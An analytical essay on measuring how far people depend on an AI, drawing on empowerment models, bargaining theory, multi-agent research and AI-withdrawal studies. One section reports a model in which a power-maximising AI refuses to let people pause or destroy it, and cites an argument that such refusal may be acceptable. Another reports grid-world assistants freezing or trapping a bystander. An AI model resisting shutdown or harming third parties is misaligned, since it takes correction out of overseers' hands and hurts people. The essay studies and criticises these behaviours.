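Oberman acknowledges that his index always compares the person with her unaided self on the first day, and that he assumes in his model that she never loses skill. He gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone. If the town's operators lost their skills while the manual plant stayed open, the model would still count 6 projects that the council could secure, even if the operators could run the plant well enough for only 3. Oberman expects that including such losses would add a kind of harm that would not be limited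 by either of the safeguards he studies, a cap on the AI's influence and a regular reset of its memory.

### Whether the AI would allow people to pause it

The follow-up predicts that an AI that maximises human power would protect its own functioning and might sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. The evidence is a small mathematical model, not an experiment. In the model, one person can attain y goals while the AI runs and x while it doesn't. The AI can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button, and each enabled button gives her one more thing she can choose to bring about. The AI assumes she presses them at fixed rates.

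In the model's simplest setting, the AI tries to keep the average of 1/n low over time, where n is the number of goals that she can attain. With the pause button disabled, n is always y. With the button enabled, n is y + 1 while the AI runs and x + 1 while it is paused. If p is the share of time that she keeps it paused, a very patient AI will enable the button only if:

(1 − p)/(y + 1) + p/(x + 1) < 1/y

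For the town with its manual plant open, y is 10 and x is 6, so the AI allows pausing if it expects to be paused less than 17.5% of the time. After the plant closes, x is 2 and the limit drops to 3.75%. If the town could do just as well without the AI, the left side would be 1/11 for any p, and the AI would always leave the button on. So in this model, the AI refuses a pause only because the town relies on it. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, with 100 goals when the AI runs and 90 when it doesn't, the limit is about 9%.

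The town's reliance on the AI explains most, but not all, of the AI's resistance to the destroy button. If we ignore pausing and assume that the AI discounts the future by 1% a year, it leaves the destroy button on only if the chance that the town will press it in a given year is below about 0.1% with the manual plant open, or 0.02% with it closed. Even if the town didn't rely on the AI at all, the limit would be about 0.8%, because a destroyed AI can't be paused or restarted and the model counts this as a loss of options.

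Heitzig and Potham reply that an AI would refuse a pause only when refusing increased human power as they measure it, so it isn't clear that refusing is bad. An AI that pumps a town's only water perhaps shouldn't stop because someone pressed a button by accident. But the person in the model presses the buttons at a fixed rate and for no reason. The AI would therefore treat a council that paused it because the water tasted strange the same as a careless one. The AI also relies on its own estimate of how much it helps, so if that estimate wrongly counted the water as good, the AI might refuse the pause that would let someone find the fault.

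As a remedy, both papers suggest making the AI plan as if it might fail. The follow-up recommends an assumed failure rate higher than the rate at which the AI discounts the future. Suppose the AI discounts by 1% a year and assumes a 2% chance each year that it will stop for good. About two thirds of the weight in its calculation then falls on the time after it has stopped. The average of 1/n is 0.144 with the manual plant open and 0.366 with it closed, the same as if the council could always attain 6.9 projects with the plant open and 2.7 with it closed. The AI would then have a strong reason to keep the manual plant open.

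In another version, the AI assumes a small chance that it will become corrupted and start to reduce people's power. This is closer to Oberman's worst case, except that the designer sets the probability of corruption. The follow-up proposes both versions but doesn't test them in experiments.

### Helping one person at another's expense

So far, one person or one council has received all the help. Yang and colleagues studied what happens to a *bystander*, someone who shares a space with an assistant that serves somebody else. They built grids of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each took the shortest route to a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them arrived. They trained the assistant, which could move boxes, either to maximise the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

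The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. They counted the bystander as disempowered if his total effective empowerment over a run was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Layouts where it disempowered the bystander: maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
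| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the two most capable assistants. Neither objective mentioned the bystander, and he lost out in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stayed in it. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when he tried to move near the user.

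Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze him to remove it. The other kind of assistant assumed the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it already allowed for his movements.

A further test covered 106 layouts where an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. This time the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals.

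A plain sum of each person's power in bits can still favour one person heavily. If the user goes from 2 options to 8 and the bystander from 2 to 1, the sum rises from 2 bits to 3. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives more weight to whoever has least. In its simplest form, it minimises the sum of 1/n over everyone, where n is the number of options a person has. Here that total starts at 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and once the bystander has only one option, it stays above 1 however many options the user gains.

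These results also depend on whether the measure counts the assistant's help as the bystander's own. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere but left it there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. Yang and colleagues describe this as disempowerment by omission. The bystander scored higher with an assistant that acted at random, because it would sometimes move the box. But he couldn't move boxes himself and would have stayed in the corner without an assistant, so he lost no power compared with having none.

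Comparing against the random assistant may also have lowered the rates for the assistants that could freeze people. The random assistant presumably froze the bystander now and then, which would have left him less empowerment to lose. This could account for part of the drop to 27%.

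## Measuring leverage by what people lose if the AI stops cooperating

Whether the trapped bystander had lost anything depended on whether Yang and colleagues compared his assistant with a random one or with none. A measure of leverage needs a comparison too. The withdrawal loss compares what people can get with and without the AI's cooperation, which fits Emerson's idea of dependence. To define it over a period of T weeks, let V be the total value to people of what happens in that time:

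L(T) = (max over their plans of V if the AI cooperates) − (max over their plans of V if the AI stops)

In each maximum, people choose the plan that is best for them in that case. For T = 1, this gives the earlier waterworks figures of 1 before the manual plant closes and 10 after.

Losing an alternative that people would not use while the AI cooperates can raise L but never lower it, because the loss leaves the first maximum unchanged and can't raise the second. This applies to standby equipment, rival suppliers and old skills. It doesn't apply to things that people use together with the AI's help. If the dairy closed, for example, the town would want less water and would lose less if the AI stopped cooperating.

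### Adding time

Suppose a town permanently lost its water supply but could rebuild its manual plant in 30 weeks. Over 100 weeks, it would lose 10 a week until the plant was ready and 1 a week afterwards, for a total of 30 × 10 + 70 × 1 = 370. If it had kept the plant in reserve, it would lose 1 a week throughout, for a total of 100 × 1 = 100.

The closure therefore adds 270 (9 a week for 30 weeks) to the loss over any period of 30 weeks or more. The ratio varies much more with the period. The closure multiplies the loss by 10 over ten weeks, by 3.7 over a hundred and by only 1.27 over a thousand, so a headline such as "dependence has risen tenfold" partly reflects the period chosen. The rebuilding time matters most. A town that kept the land, the drawings and a stock of spare parts, and could rebuild in 5 weeks, would cut the 270 to 45 without running a second plant.

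Measuring losses over a short period can also miss dependence. If the town's water tower holds a week's supply, residents lose nothing when the AI stops cooperating for a week, whether or not the town has the manual plant.

### Stopping, doing harm, and time to react

The definition assumes that the AI only stops cooperating and that people adjust at once, and other assumptions give different figures. In the table, illness from contaminated water costs 40, and the operator earns 3 a week from the town while the plant runs.

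| Assumption (one week) | Manual plant open | Manual plant closed |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops, and the town switches at once | 1 | 10 |
| AI stops, and the town needs a week to switch | 10 | 10 |
| AI contaminates the water, and the town drinks it | 50 | 50 |
| AI does its worst, and the town has planned for that | 1 | 10 |
| AI stops, less what the operator would lose | −2 | 7 |

An alternative lowers the loss only if people can switch to it. If the town keeps its habits for the whole period, the loss is 10 whether or not the manual plant is open, so a measure that holds people's behaviour fixed doesn't change when the plant closes. Real towns adjust slowly, but the delay matters less over a longer period. With the manual plant open, the loss over 100 weeks is 109 if the town takes a week to switch and 100 if it switches immediately.

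The figure of 50 is the worst the AI could do to a town that suspected nothing. It is the same before and after the closure, because people would drink the water before they could switch. If the town expects the worst, it refuses the AI's water and gets 9 before the closure or 0 after it. This is the guaranteed value that Oberman calculates, and the loss is again 1 or 10. The 50 is the right figure for how much damage a hijacked AI could do, but the loss from stopping is a better measure of whether the town has come to depend on the AI, because it rises with the closure.

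### Adding up losses across people

The town's total loss depends on whom the AI cuts off. Suppose ten households each value a week's water at 1, and a household that lost its supply could carry water from a neighbour but would be 0.2 worse off for the effort. If the AI cut off one household, that household would lose 0.2, and adding up this loss for all ten gives 2. If the AI cut off all ten at once, no neighbour would have water to share, and together they would lose 10. Adding up what each household would lose if cut off alone can therefore understate the leverage of an AI that can stop serving everybody.

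Adding up losses can also overstate people's safety. The total is 10 whether ten households lose 1 each or one household with a dialysis patient loses 10. If the AI can threaten households one at a time, the household with the dialysis patient has far more reason to give in than any of the ten. Measuring losses in money, as with willingness to pay, makes them easy to add but gives too much weight to a rich household's lawn.

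### What the supplier would lose

The last row of the table subtracts the operator's loss from the town's, in the manner of Emerson's power advantage. The sign changes with the closure, because the operator needed the town's payments more than the town needed the operator before it, and the town has more to lose afterwards. The difference is a reasonable guide to who will get the better of a bargain, but a net of 0 can still mean that each side has a great deal to lose. The subtraction also assumes that whoever makes the threat bears the operator's loss, but a thief with the operator's passwords loses nothing when the town stops paying.

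The economist Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, separated the two losses. Several authors had recently proposed measuring A's power over B by the changes A can cause in B's behaviour. Harsanyi argued that an adequate measure must also include the *costs* of A's power, which are what A gives up to acquire or use it, and its *strength*, which is what B would lose by refusing to comply. In the waterworks example, the operator's loss of 3 belongs to the costs, and the town's loss of 1 or 10 is the strength. The friend whose restaurant tips someone always follows has a large effect on behaviour, at 3.46 bits, but the strength of the friend's power is close to zero because the person would lose almost nothing by ignoring a tip.

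Strength in Harsanyi's sense covers more than dependence, because B's loss from refusing can come either from A withholding something or from A punishing him. For cases where both parties can press each other, he used bargaining theory to develop a somewhat different measure, and *Measurement of social power in n‐person reciprocal power situations*, also from 1962, extends the approach to many people at once. Rausser and Swinnen, in a later book on bargaining, credit him with bringing mathematical rigour to a subject previously left to sociologists. They also point out that John Nash's original bargaining problem takes as given what each party gets if the talks fail, which is what the closure changes for the town.

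De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, combines the two sides in one number. He lets A's attitude to B, written f, run from −1 (pure hostility) through 0 (indifference) to 1 (pure goodwill), and A gives weight to B's welfare accordingly. With π(f) for B's average welfare in the resulting equilibria, A's *potential power* over B is:

P = ∫ from −1 to 1 of |π(f) − π(0)| df

In his example, God alone decides whether a man is saved (worth 100 to the man) or damned (−100), and God doesn't care which. The man's average payoff is 0 at f = 0, 100 with God's goodwill and −100 with God's hostility, so P is 200. Dividing by the range of the man's payoffs gives 1, which is total power.

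For an AI that gains nothing from either running or stopping, the formula gives 1 with the manual plant open and 10 with it closed, the same as the withdrawal loss. If the operator earns 3 a week from running the plant, it would stop only if it were fairly hostile, with an attitude below −0.75 while the manual plant is open or below −0.23 after the closure. The figures therefore drop to 0.25 and about 7.7. This seems to me a better way to treat the operator's stake than subtracting it, since the figure can't go negative and the town's loss still dominates when it is large. It requires putting the town's welfare and the operator's on the same scale, which De Luca acknowledges.

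### Dependence theory in multi-agent systems

In the 1990s, researchers began studying dependence in multi-agent systems, where several programs or robots act in one environment. Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, argued that one agent's dependence on another predicts the other's power to influence it, much as Emerson had argued about people. Castelfranchi, Cesta and colleagues, in *Foundations for Interaction*, went further and argued that any theory of how autonomous agents interact presupposes a theory of their interdependence. They defined x as depending on y for an act if the act would help bring about something that x wants and that y can bring about but x can't. By this definition, the town did not depend on the AI for water until the manual plant closed. Sichman and Demazeau, in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, described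 a mechanism that lets an agent work out its own dependence relations. They used a looser test, in which an agent depends on any other that can help it reach a goal or prevent it from doing so. By that test, the town depended on the AI from the start.

*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) takes from an earlier theory of trust the distinction between *strong dependence*, where A needs B, and *weak dependence*, where A is merely better off relying on B. The town is weakly dependent on the AI while it would lose 1 without it, and strongly dependent when it would have no water at all. The kind of dependence also varies with the goal. Operators ten years out of practice can still supply water worth 2, which might be enough for drinking but not for the dairy, so the town would depend on the AI weakly for drinking water and strongly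 for the dairy. The paper also treats dependence as something A believes, so a council that wrongly thought its operators had forgotten everything would count as strongly dependent.

In *Dependence Theory via Game Theory*, Grossi and Turrini aimed to give dependence theory the mathematics it lacked. They define a player as depending on another for an outcome if, in that outcome, the other plays the strategy that is best for the first player. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both defect, neither depends on the other, because each plays the strategy that is best for itself. If both cooperate, each depends on the other, because each plays the strategy that is best for the other. If only one cooperates, the defector depends on the cooperator, but the cooperator does not depend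 on the defector.

Grossi and Turrini were mainly interested in cycles, in which A relies on B, B on C and C on A, because a cycle gives everyone in it a reason to agree to exchange favours. Their definition doesn't measure how much is at stake. Both before and after the closure, the town is better off if the plant runs than if it stops, so the same relation holds whether the loss is 1 or 10.

Some measures with similar names don't capture what people would lose if an AI stopped cooperating. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three agents to push a box together and measured each agent's dependence on the others by how sharply its actions change with their positions and movements. A robot that swerves to avoid another would score as dependent on it, though it might do better if the other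 were gone. *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, an unreviewed forum post, measures how much the outcome varies with a player's choices when everyone's strategy is fixed. A player who always does the same thing scores zero, so an AI that had pumped water every week for ten years would appear to have no influence.

### A measure that agents can train on

The closest thing to a withdrawal loss in machine learning is in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023). Li and Dennis were worried that teams of agents trained only to maximise reward can end up organised so that one failure ruins everyone. In their example, a group of agents makes a product from raw material. Each agent can do every step alone, or they can form an assembly line, which is faster but stops if any one of them stops.

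They define the *one-step adversarial power* of agent j over agent i as the difference between what i can expect if everyone behaves as usual and what i can expect if j spends one step doing whatever is worst for i:

power of j over i = i's expected return − min over j's actions of i's expected return

After that step, j goes back to its usual behaviour. Agent i keeps its existing policy throughout, which may include a backup plan, but i can't make a new one. If every action open to j is equally bad for i, j has no power over i, because j's choice makes no difference to i.

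Applying this to the waterworks gives some of the figures in the table above. If the AI can only run or stop, and the town's policy is to start the manual plant when the taps run dry, the AI's power is 1 before the closure and 10 after it. If it can also contaminate the water, its power is 50 both before and after. The measure counts a permanent stop as one week's stop, so it doesn't produce the 370. And because the comparison starts from what j usually does, an AI that had already stopped the plant would have no power, though the town would do a great deal to get the water back.

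Each agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, where the designer chooses λ. In a small game that Li and Dennis call attack-defence, a player who chooses X earns 3 if the other player behaves and 0 if the other attacks. A player who chooses Y earns 2 in either case. After the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is still worth 2, so Y, the cautious choice, is better once λ exceeds 1/3. A larger version has five choices that earn 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 if the other player behaves and −2, 0, 0.75, 1 and 1 if it attacks. The best choice changes from the first to the second when λ passes 0.2, to the third at 0.4, to the fourth at 0.67 and to the fifth at 1.

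The weight can also be read as a probability. If the other player attacks with probability λ, X earns 3(1 − λ) on average, which is the same 3 − 3λ. Li and Dennis build on this equivalence to argue that even longer games always have an equilibrium, in which every agent balances reward and power as well as it can given what the others do. Nash's theorem doesn't directly establish this, because the payoffs now depend on the strategies.

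The town's decision about its manual plant has the same form. Suppose upkeep costs 0.5 a week, or 50 over 100 weeks, and having the plant ready reduces the loss by 270. The plant is worth keeping if λ is above 50/270, or about 0.19. λ should be higher than the chance that the AI fails, which would be the right weight if breakdowns were the only concern, because someone who controls the AI could demand favours every week without ever stopping the pumps.

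Li and Dennis noticed a problem with penalising power only at the start. Suppose the agents choose to work separately, and then one of them misbehaves. If the penalty doesn't apply after that, the others will go back to the assembly line and trust the agent that has just failed, because in the model an agent can't fail twice. Li and Dennis therefore apply the penalty in every state.

They propose two training methods. *Sample-based power regularization* (SBPR) replaces a teammate's action with the most damaging one with probability λ at each step, so that the agent learns to cope. It is simple, but if λ is tiny the agent rarely experiences an attack. *Power regularization via intrinsic motivation* (PRIM) calculates the power at every step and subtracts it from the reward. This gives a steadier signal but needs a simulator that can go back and try a different action.

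They tested both on a grid version of *Overcooked*, a game in which players cook soup together. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The agents share a pot in the middle, and each also has a private pot further away. In 105 steps, they can make 7 soups with an assembly line at the shared pot, 8 if each uses its private pot, and 9 if one uses the shared pot and the other its private pot. But in the fastest arrangement, the tomato agent passes the shared pot and could drop a tomato into the onion soup, and nobody could take it out. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion that carries a penalty of 100,000. The weight λ was 0.25 in the first version and 0.0001 in the second.

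| Version and training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Soup, SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Soup, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 104.7 | 140,000 | 242,000 |
| Explosion, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,000 | 78,000 |
| Explosion, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

Each power figure is the total over all steps of a run, averaged over five runs. In the soup version, both methods reduced reward by about a tenth and power by more than half. Only PRIM avoided the risk of explosion. SBPR needed a good deal of tuning, and with some settings its agents ignored power.

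This is evidence that a penalty on power can teach agents to keep an alternative while giving up only a modest amount of reward. It is limited evidence for the waterworks. The agents in the *Overcooked* tests share one reward, so none of them can gain from a threat, and Li and Dennis leave attacks lasting several steps to future work. For teams of more than two, they average the power over all teammates, but leave open whether that is the right way to combine it. An agent that could lose 9 to one teammate and nothing to two others has the same average as one that could lose 3 to each, although the first is exposed to a single teammate.

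The penalty also applies to the town, which is the exposed agent. A designer could instead penalize the AI for its power over the town. Unlike the versions in *Be Considerate*, this penalty would rise on the day the manual plant closed, even if the AI never stopped pumping.

### Objections

Any good service has a large withdrawal loss, meaning people lose a lot if it stops. The measure would therefore rate a drug that saves lives, or a bridge that saves an hour's drive, as more powerful than a useless gadget, and a regulator who tried to lower the number would be working against the things people most want. This objection remains for the systems that matter, because the waterworks AI, unlike the bridge, can make demands.

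It is better to look at what people could fall back on as well as what they would lose. Suppose the AI's water is worth 10 to the town and the manual plant has closed. Now suppose instead that the plant stays open and the AI improves its water until it is worth 19. In both cases the town would lose 10 if the AI stopped, so whoever controls the AI could demand equally large favours. But if the town refused, it would have nothing in the first case, while in the second it would still have 9, as much as it had before the AI came.

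For the same reason, a penalty on the AI need not discourage good service. Let S be the value people get with the AI's cooperation and F the value of their fallback, so that the loss is S − F. An AI that maximises S − λ(S − F) is maximising:

(1 − λ)S + λF

As long as λ is below 1, the AI gains from improving its service and from the town keeping a good alternative. An AI with λ = 0.5 would give equal weight to the manual plant's water and its own. If λ is above 1, the AI gains by making its service worse.

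Another valid objection is that the measure requires information about what people value, whereas empowerment requires only a list of actions and sensors. If the designer's estimate of the value of water is wrong, the calculated loss will be too, so the direction of a change is safer to rely on than its size. People may also have reasons to misstate their losses. A town that feared demands from whoever controls the AI would understate how badly it needed the water, because an accurate published figure would let them work out how much to ask for.

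Finally, the second half of the formula describes something that usually hasn't happened. The council can look up what it pays for water, but it can only guess what it would do without the AI until someone tries it. Running the manual plant for a week every year would show how the town handles short stops, but not how it would fare in the thirtieth week. The best evidence for that comes from real withdrawals.

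## Evidence from cases where AI access was removed

When an AI stops working for someone, the loss can take three forms. The person may lose only *convenience*, and get the same result with more effort or at a higher price. They may have lost *skill*, so that they now do worse alone than before they had the AI. Or they may have *no substitute*, because neither they nor another supplier can do the job. At the waterworks, the town would lose 1 a week while the manual plant is in good order, all of it convenience. With operators ten years out of practice it would lose 8, of which 7 is lost skill. After the closure it would lose 10, because there is no substitute.

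Few real cases measure both how well people work without AI and how good the substitutes are. Researchers who remove an AI in an experiment generally ask people not to use another one, so the experiment measures participants' skill but not the substitutes. When a company cuts off a customer, the customer can still turn to rival suppliers, so the case may show how good the substitutes are but very little about skill.

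### Taking the assistant away in an experiment

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 increasingly hard fraction problems. For the first 12, 191 participants had a sidebar with OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems unaided.

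The experiment compares people who never had the assistant with people who had it and lost it. Any gap between the groups reflects harm from having used the assistant, in addition to the loss of its help. The other two experiments used the same design, one with fractions again and one with reading comprehension, and each also ended with three problems to be done without the assistant.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: never had the assistant | Solved: had it and lost it | Skipped: never had it | Skipped: had it and lost it |
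|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could solve that many by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with the assistant, so the assistant group kept more of its weakest participants. The second experiment corrected this by testing everyone before the assistant was available. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which was removed at the same time as the assistant. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and a 6-point gap is less than a fifth of a problem per person. It was still statistically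 significant, though the difference in skipping was not.

If we count a skipped problem as unsolved, about half of each gap is extra skipping (9 of the 17 points, 3 of the 6 and 7 of the 13). Participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay didn't depend on how many problems they solved, so they lost nothing by skipping. The withdrawal loss, by contrast, assumes that people do the best they can without the AI. People in a town short of water would presumably try harder than someone paid $2.60 for 13 minutes of fractions, and part of the measured loss might disappear if the answers mattered. Liu and colleagues take the skipping more seriously, suggesting that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder and the next request for help more tempting.

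How people used the assistant also seems to matter, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the assistant reported using it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 12% who reported not using it at all solved 89%. Their experience was much the same as the control group's, yet they scored 12 points higher. They must have been more able or more diligent to begin with, which the three easy problems in the pretest couldn't detect. The difference between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints may have a similar explanation.

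These sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and the unaided problems came immediately afterward. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or grow with months of daily use.

### Longer use, and skills that people never learned

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several studies that come closer to ordinary use, including an experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025). Pupils with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better than pupils without it while practising, but worse once they had to work alone. A second version, which guided pupils instead of simply helping on request, largely prevented the harm. The loss therefore depends partly on how the service is designed, which matters for the waterworks too. A control system that made the operators choose some of the valve settings themselves might keep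 them in practice.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers working with an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code). Those randomly given access to AI showed less mastery of the library when assessed than those without it. They had never learned the skill, but the withdrawal loss is the same as if they had lost it, because they have less to fall back on when the AI goes. However, an operator who once ran the plant manually might recover his skill with a month of practice, whereas someone who learned the job with the AI would have to start from the beginning. The control group matters because a test that compares people with their own past performance would miss skills they never gained.

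Not every experiment finds that using AI harms people's later work without it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants looked for the root cause of a problem, some with an AI assistant, and then all answered questions without it. Earlier AI use harmed neither the more educated nor the less educated participants, and it modestly helped the less educated. However, the questions were about the task they had just finished and the cause they had proposed, so participants who had reached a good diagnosis with the assistant's help could still remember it. Liu and colleagues set new problems, which is a harder test and more relevant to a town that has to run its own plant next week. The two results are compatible, because people can remember what an AI told them and still be worse at solving a new problem alone.

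*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study in which people judged claims with AI help over several weeks. Their accuracy rose while they had help. However, their accuracy before getting help in each session didn't detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI fell from week to week.

The other finding comes from a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced an AI that helps to spot them, and in 22.4% afterwards.

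A drop of six points, about a fifth of the original rate, would be serious if the AI had caused it. But the study was observational and compared two periods, so other changes between them, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could account for part of the drop. The two rates also aren't enough to calculate the loss from withdrawing the AI, because both describe the doctors working without it. Suppose the doctors find adenomas in 30% of examinations when they have the AI. Taking it away would have lowered the rate by 1.6 points when their unaided rate was 28.4%, and would lower it by 7.6 points now that their unaided rate is 22.4%. Most of that loss would come from the fall in their unaided rate, even though the AI's contribution might look modest to anyone who compared 30% with the old rate.

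### When the supplier withdraws

Commercial withdrawals are common, but most come with notice and an alternative to buy. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models from its API, the interface that other companies' programs use to reach its models. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that requests for a retired model are not redirected, so any program that still uses one after 11 December will get an error. Developers can fix most programs by changing the model's name, though some settings differ. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data will stop working the same day.

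This is one of the few cases where we can put a price on the loss. Suppose a company uses GPT-5 mini to sort customer messages, sending it 100 million tokens (the pieces of text by which OpenAI charges) a month and getting back 10 million. At the prices TecAdmin lists, this costs $45 a month. The recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost $150, so the company would lose $105 a month, less whatever the improvement in quality is worth to it. A smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost $15. If Luna does the job well enough, the company saves money and loses only the time it takes to switch.

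The loss here is one of convenience, and a measure that used the recommended replacement as the alternative could badly overstate it. But OpenAI also supplies all the recommended replacements. The retirement shows what customers lose when one product is withdrawn and its supplier keeps cooperating, but it doesn't show what they would lose if OpenAI stopped serving them altogether.

A threat of that kind arose in August 2026. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, offers models from several companies, and OpenAI had supplied some of them for nearly four years. In mid-August, Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract on 12 November because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it gave the longest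 notice the contract allowed but would not provide any new models in the meantime.

Cursor's users had good alternatives. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic, and within hours Anthropic announced that it would increase computing capacity for its Claude models on Cursor. Users who wanted OpenAI's models could install OpenAI's own coding tool inside Cursor or pay OpenAI directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), paying OpenAI directly would not restore autocompletion, background agents or several other features.

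The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement under which Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get the newer GPT-6 family. So there is no record of how fast its users would have switched or what they would have lost, and neither can be inferred from the 5%. Users might have replaced that 5% with Claude in an afternoon, or it might have consisted of the tasks that no other model did as well.

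The episode does show a supplier threatening to withdraw and then reaching a bargain. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement includes stronger protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs. That looks like the kind of concession that leverage can bring. But neither company disclosed the financial terms, and OpenAI also had something to lose. Clubic relays TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI didn't want to abandon a popular coding tool while trying to raise revenue before a stock-market listing. If so, both of Emerson's equations applied, and an observer who saw only the threat would have overestimated OpenAI's advantage. The leverage belonged to OpenAI and not to its models, which did not decide whether they went on serving Cursor.

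People given eleven weeks' notice have time to arrange a substitute, so they may lose much less than they would in a sudden failure. Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, which began at the end of March 2023 and lasted about four weeks, came with almost no warning. But ChatGPT was only four months old, and Italian users still had the methods they had relied on the previous autumn. Even a complete record of those weeks would therefore provide little evidence about the loss of skill after years of use.

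### What users' conversations reveal about reliance

Another source of evidence is what people tell an AI about their reliance on it. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, and their colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on the company's consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. They mainly studied conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but they also rated each conversation for reliance, which they thought might make such distortion more likely.

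To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model first screened out those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale. Each level describes how well the user would manage without access, so the ratings are the closest anyone has come to estimating a withdrawal loss for so many conversations. The rates come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

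| Reliance | What the conversation suggests | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user functions normally without the AI | Nearly all |
| Mild | Habitual checking, or discomfort without the AI, but normal functioning | About 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning without it, and distress when it is unavailable | About 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | The user can't function without it | About 1 in 2,500 |

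Severe reliance is rare, but about 40,000 chatbot conversations a day would show it if there were 100 million a day in total, the number Sharma and colleagues assume to illustrate their other rates.

They also examined summaries of the 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance. Nearly all involved intensive use, and some users worried about message limits or about losing a conversation. Most had some human support but felt that it left gaps. In about a quarter of cases, other support was absent, estranged or explicitly rejected. This is the study's closest estimate of how many people lack a substitute, but it combines people who have nobody to turn to with people who have turned somebody away. The second group still has an alternative, though it may be no use to them while they refuse it.

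Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is some reason to trust them. But that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would meet it on every conversation except the severe ones. The screening step also dropped a little over 10% of the conversations that should have gone to the larger model. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

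A bigger difficulty is that nobody in the study lost access. A user who writes that he can't get through the day without Claude might manage well if he lost it. Conversely, someone who has forgotten how to write a report unaided has no reason to mention it while the AI writes his reports, so his conversations would show no reliance. The scale therefore detects distress better than loss of skill.

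It also picks up personal reliance better than reliance at work. The screening removed purely technical conversations, and software development accounts for about 40% of use on the site. A company whose programmers could no longer maintain their own code without Claude would probably not appear in the figures, although its withdrawal loss might be very large. The sample also excludes use of Claude through other companies' products.

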